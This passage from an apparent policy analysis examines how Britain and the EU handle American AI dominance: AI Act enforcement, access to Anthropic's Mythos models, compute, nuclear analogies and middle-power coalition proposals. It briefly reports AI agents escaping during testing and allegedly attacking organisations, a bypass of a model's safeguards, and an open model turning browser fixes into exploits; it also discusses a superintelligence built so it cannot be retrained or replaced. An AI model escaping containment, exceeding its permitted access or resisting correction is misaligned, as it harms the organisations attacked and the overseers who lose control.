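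On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the Union.

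### The research exemption

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Both companies were testing when their agents got out, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over what happened. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get round this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

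The wording of the exemption partly supports each side. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't try out a product on the public and claim the exemption for research. An agent that breaks into a real company has clearly acted in real-world conditions. But the drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, and neither company planned for its agent to escape.

The Commission may do better to concentrate on what the companies sold after the escape. If a developer put the model that escaped on the European market, the escape is evidence of how well the developer had assessed that model's risks. This argument depends on which versions escaped and which went on sale.

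Losing the point would do more than deprive the Commission of two possible fines. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Union would have legal powers over the finished product but very little say over the internal development that worries the directors of Britain's institute.

### The wait for Claude Mythos

Anthropic first gave a preview of Claude Mythos to about 200 organisations, including the American government, because the model had found thousands of software flaws. European governments wanted it for the same reason. The Union negotiated for five months before getting access, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

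By June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An American export ban of 12 June then barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the only way to comply immediately was to switch both models off for everyone.

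Anthropic objected that the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The US order cut off ENISA, while some companies that joined the programme early, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version. Constantin (2026) finds in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the export rule, rather than merit, decided who kept access.

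The Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. A spokesman called the order another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks. It never explained them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

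ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, after the Union had spent five months trying to obtain it. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (New Indian Express, 2026) reports the 10 September announcement and adds that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic had just replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to American organisations.

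The Commission's new powers may have helped, since access came less than six weeks after they took effect. Virkkunen had said that from August developers would have to grant access where the AI Office needed it, but her spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The powers would also have been of doubtful use for Mythos 5.1, because the Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market. Although the Commission can stop a company from selling a model in Europe, it cannot require the company to sell one there.

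### Computing power and leading models

Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run a frontier model. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated each country's share of the total performance of known AI computing clusters. The table adds each power's main developers and largest publicly owned machine.

| | Share of known AI computing, May 2025 | Largest public machine | Leading models in 2026 |
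|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | El Capitan, about 44,500 AI chips (2024) | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini |
| China | About 15% | Not disclosed | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen |
| European Union | About 5% | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 (2025) | Mistral |
| United Kingdom | Part of the remaining 5% | Isambard-AI, about 5,400 (2025) | None of its own at the frontier |

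The percentages are rough because Epoch AI found only a minority of the world's AI computers, probably missed more in China than elsewhere, and companies have built a great deal since. The machines use different chips, so their chip counts are not fully comparable. American companies have private clusters much larger than any public machine in the table.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. Britain looks stronger if Google DeepMind, which works on Gemini, counts as British despite its American owner.

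### Attempts to build a European alternative

The Union has started with publicly funded computers that researchers and start-ups can share. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for these, which it calls "AI factories". In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, or about four times as many as JUPITER.

In October 2025, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* announced a European Frontier AI initiative, with Union-wide competitions to develop frontier models. In July 2026, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* promised that a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity would be ready by the end of the year and would show how critical sectors such as energy and finance could use models safely. The platform will be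 more useful if foreign developers supply their best models.

Mistral is the Union's main hope of having its own models. Three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own computers. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, mostly from ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models.

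President Macron has pressed for this kind of independence longer than most European leaders. At a Paris summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and urged the public to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The French state has also agreed to buy Atos's supercomputer business, whose machines simulate nuclear explosions for the weapons programme. Macron's case resembles de Gaulle's argument that France should not depend on an ally whose decisions it cannot control.

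These efforts still rely heavily on foreign suppliers. JUPITER uses American chips, and so does the data centre that Mistral planned near Paris. Much of Macron's €109 billion was to come from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Europe would control the buildings and some of the models, but it could not expand or replace the computers without American consent.

### How it compares with the French bomb

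France also began well behind the leading nuclear powers, short of money and with the Americans unwilling to help. It still built its own nuclear force, which makes it an attractive example for supporters of European AI.

The first difference is cost. The French nuclear programme took roughly 1 per cent of national income at its most expensive, in the 1960s. The same share today would be about €30 billion a year. In early 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $650 billion that year, roughly twenty times as much, with most of it going to data centres.

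The Union as a whole could spend much more. One per cent of its income is about €180 billion a year, nearly a third of what the four companies planned to spend. But 27 governments would have to agree on what to build and where, while de Gaulle needed the agreement of only his own. The €20 billion for gigafactories, to be spent over several years, is about a ninth of the €180 billion that one per cent would provide in a single year.

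Europe also has less time than France had to build its nuclear force. France took a little over five years from Mendès France's meeting of December 1954 to its first test, and another twelve to send a missile submarine on patrol. It could take this long because its goal hardly changed, since a bomb that could destroy a city in 1945 could still destroy one in 1960. Language models that were among the best in 2023 are now far behind, so a European programme would have to catch up with the leaders while they keep improving.

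Catching up part of the way is easier in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. France had to work out for itself how to make a thermonuclear warhead, but AI developers publish many of their methods, and some release whole models. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for an Austrian research institute, Späth (2026) points out that openly available models have repeatedly come close to the leading ones within months. He concludes that states other than the United States and China can have enough AI for their strategic needs without building frontier models, though this depends on whether the leading companies find ways to stop others from copying their work.

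Whether a weaker product is enough depends on its purpose. French strategists thought a nuclear force much smaller than the Soviet Union's was enough to deter it. Similarly, a weaker AI model is enough for much public and commercial work. A tax office or a hospital needs a model that does the job reliably, and such a model remains useful even if a better one exists elsewhere. A government that holds a model's weights can also keep using that model after a foreign supplier cuts off access.

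This reasoning does not extend to cybersecurity. A respectable model gives a defender little protection if the attacker's model can find a flaw that the defender's misses. The Union spent five months pursuing Mythos because it had nothing comparable. The same may be true of AI-assisted weapons and research, where the better system can also win outright.

France's record in computers is a less encouraging precedent than its bomb. After the United States blocked the sale of large computers to its weapons laboratory, France launched a plan in 1966 to create a national computer industry. The state-backed company never caught up with the American firm IBM, and in 1975 the government merged it with a French company that was partly American-owned. Unlike the weapons programme, whose only customer, the state, would pay whatever the product cost, the computer company had to persuade ordinary buyers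 to choose it over IBM. Mistral faces much the same task against American and Chinese rivals.

### Whether regulatory power can last

Supporters of the Union's approach expect companies to accept its rules because the market is too valuable to give up. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy. It returned within a month, after OpenAI made the changes the regulator wanted. Meta and Apple delayed AI features in the Union but later launched them.

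Companies have also limited what they offer in the Union. Meta has released several openly available models under licences that exclude users based there from the versions that process images. Meta loses little by doing this, because it gives those models away. A company that charges for its models would lose more. But if the most powerful models go first to a few chosen partners, a developer can exclude Europeans without giving up much revenue.

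The American government can also prevent a sale that the developer wants. Bradford's argument assumes that companies weigh the cost of European rules against the profit from European customers. In June Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 in Europe but had to switch it off, and no European fine or concession would have changed that.

Washington objects to European penalties too. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025 his administration had barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped write the Union's technology laws, from entering the United States. The Commission went ahead with the Google fine, so such threats do not always work. But they make every decision riskier, and the Commission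 also has to consider tariffs and American support for Ukraine.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Her group and others had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". If the Commission never uses those powers, companies will learn to ignore them. But an early case that collapsed over the research exemption could do as much harm.

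Europe has some means of retaliation. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that countries can gain influence from the parts of the supply chain they control, and gives ASML's chipmaking machines as an example. No other company makes the most advanced type, and American developers could not get new chips for long without them. But a threat to withhold the machines would be hard to carry out, because ASML relies on American components and Europe would also have fewer chips.

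The Commission's strongest power, ordering a model off the market, has a similar drawback. It would cut off European users, as Washington did in June, when the Commission complained about the effect on them. Such an order would be easier to justify if the model were plainly dangerous or if Europe had a good substitute. Fines let users keep the product. The White House may also find it awkward to object to an inquiry into escaped agents when its own AI task force wants developers to report such incidents. But large developers may come to treat fines as an ordinary cost of doing business in Europe.

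## Proposals for the role of secondary AI powers

Britain can test American models and the European Union can fine the companies that make them, but neither can be sure of access to the best models. Researchers have proposed several ways for such powers to improve their position. Most of these researchers write about "middle powers", a group that also includes Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia.

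Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Most other proposals develop or combine these approaches, though in one, middle powers would try to stop the AI race.

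### Helping Washington in return for guarantees

Chatham House describes an aligned country as one that commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. It saves the expense of developing a speciality or working with other middle powers. But it also gives up the leverage these would bring, so it depends heavily on the superpower keeping its guarantee.

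In the spring of 2026 the research group Forethought published a plan for secondary AI powers to secure a better role. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. Other democracies could then have very little economic or military power. But the United States can't be certain of building it before China does, and it needs its allies' chips, machinery and diplomatic support. Forethought wants the allies to keep supplying these and to insist on access to the technology on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

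Allies would strengthen their position by hosting data centres, buying shares in AI companies and using so much AI that the companies would lose heavily if they cut them off. If Washington still refused, the allies would sell their chips and chip-making machines to China instead. Forethought admits that governments are far from considering this today.

Britain made a similar bargain in 1960, when it gained the right to buy Skybolt and let American submarines use Holy Loch. The Americans later cancelled the missile but kept the base because Macmillan would not threaten to close it. An American data centre in Britain would likewise give Britain leverage only if its government was willing to switch it off. The threat to turn to China has no nuclear precedent. Britain and France said they would build their own weapons if America refused to help, but they never proposed to get them from Moscow.

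Forethought also advises nuclear-armed middle powers to make sure they could still retaliate after an attack, because this would give them leverage over a dominant America. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a related prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would attack a rival's data centres rather than let it develop superintelligence alone. Britain seems unlikely to threaten the United States with such an attack, since it relies on the United States to service its missiles.

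If the allies fell behind anyway, Forethought would have them demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought acknowledges that the promise would bind only if no later American government could retrain or replace the system. The United States would have to hand political and military power to an AI permanently, and other countries would struggle to verify that it had done so.

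In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States similarly promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without British consent. Britain gave up its right of consent less than five years later, when it badly wanted information and had little else to trade. Forethought likewise argues that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait.

### Pooling enough capacity to have a choice

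Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the most expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs and computing centres. Each country would decide how to use AI at home. They would still buy from American companies, but would aim to have enough alternatives that no single supplier or government could stop their most important systems.

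Brookings sees the best opportunity in industrial AI, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there, accounting for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The coalition would therefore concentrate on power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where buyers might reject a Chinese supplier however low its price.

The coalition's main bargaining asset would be public purchasing. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, two hundred times the maximum public funding available for AI gigafactories in July 2026. If governments committed part of that spending in advance, companies could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did with its early aircraft. This asset should last as long as governments keep buying, but they would have to choose the coalition's products even when American ones were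 better or cheaper.

The plan also needs several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national funds would provide only tens of billions. The coalition would still depend on American hardware. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would start with, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Britain's nuclear force is similar in that it combines British submarines and warheads with American missiles. Britain has no alternative supplier of missiles, but the coalition could be somewhat better protected against a cutoff if it kept reserves of chips and used freely available models as a fallback.

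Other authors want middle powers to pool their resources, though on different scales. Liu favours small coalitions of trusted partners with complementary strengths. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, calls for joint development of advanced AI. According to its figures, the United States has nearly fourteen times the computing capacity of the other six G7 countries combined.

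After the export ban of June 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated in *The Moonshot* that a group of democracies could gain full independence by building a frontier model, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for some 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them. He sets aside $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for what he calls "effectively a package of bribes", to keep the support of voters and industries. He told the interviewer Tom Reed that the cost would rise by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay.

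Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to pay. He also expects the United States to tempt members away one at a time, and thinks Britain is the most likely to get an attractive offer. Something similar happened at Nassau, where Britain got Polaris and gave de Gaulle another reason to keep it out of the Common Market. There is little reason in the nuclear record to expect pooling to work. The wartime partnership ended with the Americans keeping the results, and NATO's multilateral force was never created.

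### Winning on deployment

Leicht would prefer most countries to buy American models and use them well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. These countries could get many of the benefits without paying to develop the models.

A country would also try to own something that stays scarce when AI makes intelligence abundant. Leicht gave Reed the example of medicines. AI might design a cure, but somebody still has to test it and build a factory to make it. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work, so the United States would have a reason to keep supplying them with AI. The advantage may not last, because the same AI could help the United States rebuild its own industry and do without these companies.

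The plan depends on access to the models. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published the paper, lists how to guarantee lasting access as one of the open questions. Leicht has since suggested that countries sign import deals with several suppliers and keep less advanced national models for essential work. Without such a reserve, a country that deployed AI successfully would be more vulnerable to losing access. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, a hospital system that had reorganised around the model would have suffered more than one that had barely started using it.

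Civil nuclear power is a better precedent here than nuclear weapons. Many countries bought reactors without having a bomb, and India gained access to foreign reactors and fuel in 2008 without becoming a recognised nuclear-weapon state. But a reactor can run for some time on fuel already delivered, whereas a supplier that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off access within minutes.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

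Under a 2025 proposal by Amadori and co-authors, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, middle powers would sign a treaty aimed at preventing anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. A country that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

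The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see more advantage in joining, and so putting pressure on the other, than in continuing to race.

A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than half that. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, whose governments might have very different priorities.

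Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls this an all-in strategy that gives members no way to back out and large rewards for defecting. Supporters answer that the treaty could punish defectors heavily, and that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed superintelligence would end its country's independence. But the government would have to believe this firmly enough to accept an economic break with the United States. European governments rely on the United States for defence as well as AI, so few are likely to accept such a break without a much greater shock than those of 2026.

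The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 also began with countries that lacked the technology, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The AI proposal adds penalties, which might make it more effective but would also demand more of the countries that sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted nuclear trade more successfully, but both superpowers supported it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American safety group, starts with the superpowers instead. The United States and China would lead the effort and be the first members of an executive council. They could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. The Netherlands and Japan could claim a place for their chip-making equipment. Britain would have to persuade the two superpowers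 that skill in testing models also counts.

MIRI thinks a coalition could detect and deter development elsewhere without every country joining, if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That makes the chip suppliers more important to the scheme than countries with little to offer besides a market or a good reputation.

### The clubs that Washington and Beijing offer

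The United States and China have meanwhile been recruiting partners. In December 2025, Washington launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Its first signatories included Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The European Union signed on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), thirteen days after the American export ban that shut off Fable 5. France had at first opposed joining.

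On the same day, 35 countries signed a broader American declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). By December the United States and nine partners had signed another declaration in San Francisco. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million and questions about who would finance it. Even if governments provided the full amount, the fund would be one two-thousandth of what Leicht thinks a frontier model would cost.

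China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. By August it had 38 members (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). President Xi called it an answer to the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

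Washington may not allow countries to belong to both organisations. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) describes a draft American letter to the 35 signatories. The draft, which Brookings notes does not name China, would bar members of Pax Silica from also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". That might rule out a joint European, Japanese and South Korean programme. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter. Kazakhstan had already joined both organisations.

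Britain accepted a narrower restriction in 1958, when it agreed not to pass American nuclear information to other countries without permission, and it received weapon designs in return. Pax Silica has not brought Britain anything comparable. Nine months after Britain became a founding signatory, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

WAICO has no close nuclear precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the same non-proliferation treaty. It offers wide membership, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its opening conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Wide membership appeals to countries with little AI of their own, but it does less for Britain or France, which would gain no special rank by joining.

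### Which bargaining assets would last

The proposals rely on a small number of assets, and each could lose its value in a different way.

| Asset | Who has it | How it could lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and memory chips | The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Rivals develop substitutes, or Washington restricts the American parts inside |
| A large market | The European Union | Companies launch elsewhere first, or Washington forbids the sale |
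| Skill in testing models | Britain | Developers withhold new models, or American testers become as good |
| Researchers | Britain, France and Canada | American companies hire them, or AI takes over more of their work |
| Legitimacy | A broad coalition of countries | The leading powers ignore it |

Chip-making equipment is probably the strongest of these assets. Britain had a comparable one in 1948, its share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. The uranium was scarce and the Americans badly wanted it, but Britain did not get much for it, perhaps because Britain needed American help even more.

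Leicht and Brookings disagree about whether to use this asset to put pressure on Washington. Leicht would threaten to withhold equipment if Washington stopped selling chips to a joint frontier project. He thinks Nvidia, which depends on that equipment, would then lobby the American government on the project's behalf. Brookings opposes such pressure because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht's threat is limited, since the Americans could avoid it by continuing to sell chips. But a coalition that used its best asset to protect its chip supply could not also use it to demand access to American models.

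Leicht argues that European officials can most easily use their market to change foreign companies' behaviour while few politicians are watching. AI is now too prominent to escape their attention, and the companies can ask the White House for help. The Commission may still win individual cases, but it can no longer expect to do so without attracting political attention.

Researchers are valuable partly because of what they learned at their last job. Leicht calls hiring them from American laboratories a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He expects this to become less useful as companies compartmentalize their secrets and let AI agents do more of the work. A reader of Forethought's plan suggested that Britain could take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, since both are registered there. This would differ from Nasser's seizure of the Suez Canal Company, because nobody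 could move the canal, while researchers can leave and companies can copy a model to a computer abroad.

Britain also has to keep updating its testing skills, because the models keep changing. Legitimacy can last longer, since a country does not lose it when the technology changes, but it is also the easiest asset for a determined superpower to disregard.

### Is a model some months behind enough?

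A country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a large arsenal because a bomb that reaches a city does the same damage however many bombs the other side has. A weaker AI model can likewise be good enough for everyday public work, but how far it trails a rival model matters far more in a direct contest such as cybersecurity.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how closely a follower can keep up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones. An independent comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 tests and separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

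| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open models, spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open models, tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Open models, tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

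The larger gap on private questions suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers can train models for them. All these estimates also leave out models that American companies use internally but have not released. They mostly reflect the work of Chinese developers, who have achieved more than any British or European company. Epoch AI compares the average gap in general ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is noticeable but much smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it.

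In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that such a gap matters little for most work. They cite the American programme that spent $27 billion from 2009 to put hospital records on computers. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in those records. The technology worked, but hospitals had not reorganised around it. They expect the same problem with AI, so a country would gain more from better organisation than from a model six months newer.

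One proposal is for middle powers to jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The model would limit what American companies could charge and serve as a backup if those companies cut off access. In May 2026, a popular Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. One reader objected that if competition already keeps prices low, Europe doesn't need to pay for another competitor. This is a good objection to the argument about prices, but it doesn't affect the model's value as a backup.

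Leicht also sees uses for models somewhat behind the frontier and would encourage companies to build them, but he opposes a large joint project to do so. He argues that other countries should buy the best American models if the United States shares them. If it withholds them, he argues, followers will be unable to copy what they cannot see, and a second-best model will not be good enough. The interruptions of 2026 fell between these cases. The June ban ended within three weeks, and Britain's testers reportedly regained permission in October. An older model would have kept most services running during either interruption, though it could not have replaced Mythos 5.1 for the testers.

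None of this shows that a lagging model could deter anyone, though one finding offers some support. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A model six or seven months behind can therefore still do real damage to a country with better AI.

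A threat to use it would still be much weaker than a nuclear threat. The attack works only until users update their browsers, and the target may already have fixed the most serious flaws. A government also could not demonstrate its ability beforehand without helping its opponent defend against it. And anyone can download GLM-5.3, so having it gives a state no special standing. The nuclear argument for a small force applies to the AI that a country needs for everyday work, but not to AI as an independent deterrent.

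### A moving frontier with no test explosion

France showed that it had the bomb by testing one in February 1960, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could define nuclear-weapon states by such tests. AI has no equivalent event. According to Brookings, South Korea's government says the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. There is no agreed threshold for how many such models, or how good a model, would make a country an AI power.

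Governments could set a threshold on a measure such as computing capacity or a score on a set of tests, but they would have to keep raising it. A country that qualified in 2025 might fall well short in 2026. This is fairer to latecomers than the treaty's cutoff date was to India, since a country could still qualify later, but neither Britain nor the Union could ever secure a permanent rank. Unlike its legal nuclear rank, which needs no upkeep, Britain's reputation in AI would probably not survive two years without new work.

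The same number of months can also become a larger disadvantage. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles at regular intervals. The leader's advantage over a follower is then:

2^(lag / doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If progress speeds up and capability doubles every two months, the same six-month lag makes the leader eight times as capable. Followers could therefore fall further behind in capability even if the lag in Epoch AI's estimates stayed the same.

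How much this lead matters depends on how quickly anyone can use it. Leicht told Reed that discovering a new material a few months early means little if a factory needs 24 months to start making it. But the lead could grow if automated factories let the leader test each discovery sooner and use the results to make the next one. It could grow further if companies are reluctant to give others access to their best AI. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones.

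### Do more AI powers add safety or danger?

Some safety advocates would prefer Britain and the European Union not to build frontier models at all. According to Leicht, they have hesitated to support European computing centres because these might add another competitor to the race. Forethought wants to strengthen middle powers, but accepts that more strong states could make war more likely, encourage reckless competition and make it harder to control technologies such as biological weapons. It also worries that alerting governments to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

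An open model adds a different risk, because its makers cannot withdraw it once it is released. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht expects Washington to object that terrorists and hostile states would get the same abilities after only four months. American companies would also have only those four months to sell their models before a free one undercut them.

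Forethought suggests that secondary powers could restrain the leaders by pressing the United States and China to slow down, and that their independence would limit the damage if American democracy failed. Leicht adds that weakness can also be dangerous, because a country that sees its rivals pulling ahead might start a war while it still has a chance of winning, or try to stop AI development by cutting off chip supplies.

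This resembles the dispute over separate nuclear decision-makers in Europe, where each additional government might deter an enemy but might also make a mistake. A simple calculation shows how much a new AI developer would have to restrain the leading ones. If two leading developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent. A third developer with the same risk raises it to about 14 per cent. To offset that increase, its influence would have to cut each leader's risk by about half.

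A country that tests models without building them does not add a risk of this kind. In the same example, if its work reduced each leader's risk from 5 to 4 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 8 per cent. That favours Britain's present role over a European frontier project, if the leaders listen to a country without a frontier model.

Leicht doubts that they would. He thinks middle powers could influence AI development only from a position of strength, which they would have to reach by pursuing their own interests first. The history of the test ban partly supports him, because Britain got a place in the negotiations by testing its own bombs. But Britain's AI institute has already influenced a leading developer without having a frontier model. After the institute reported what Mythos 5 had done on the open internet, Anthropic investigated the runs and published its own account of what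 went wrong.
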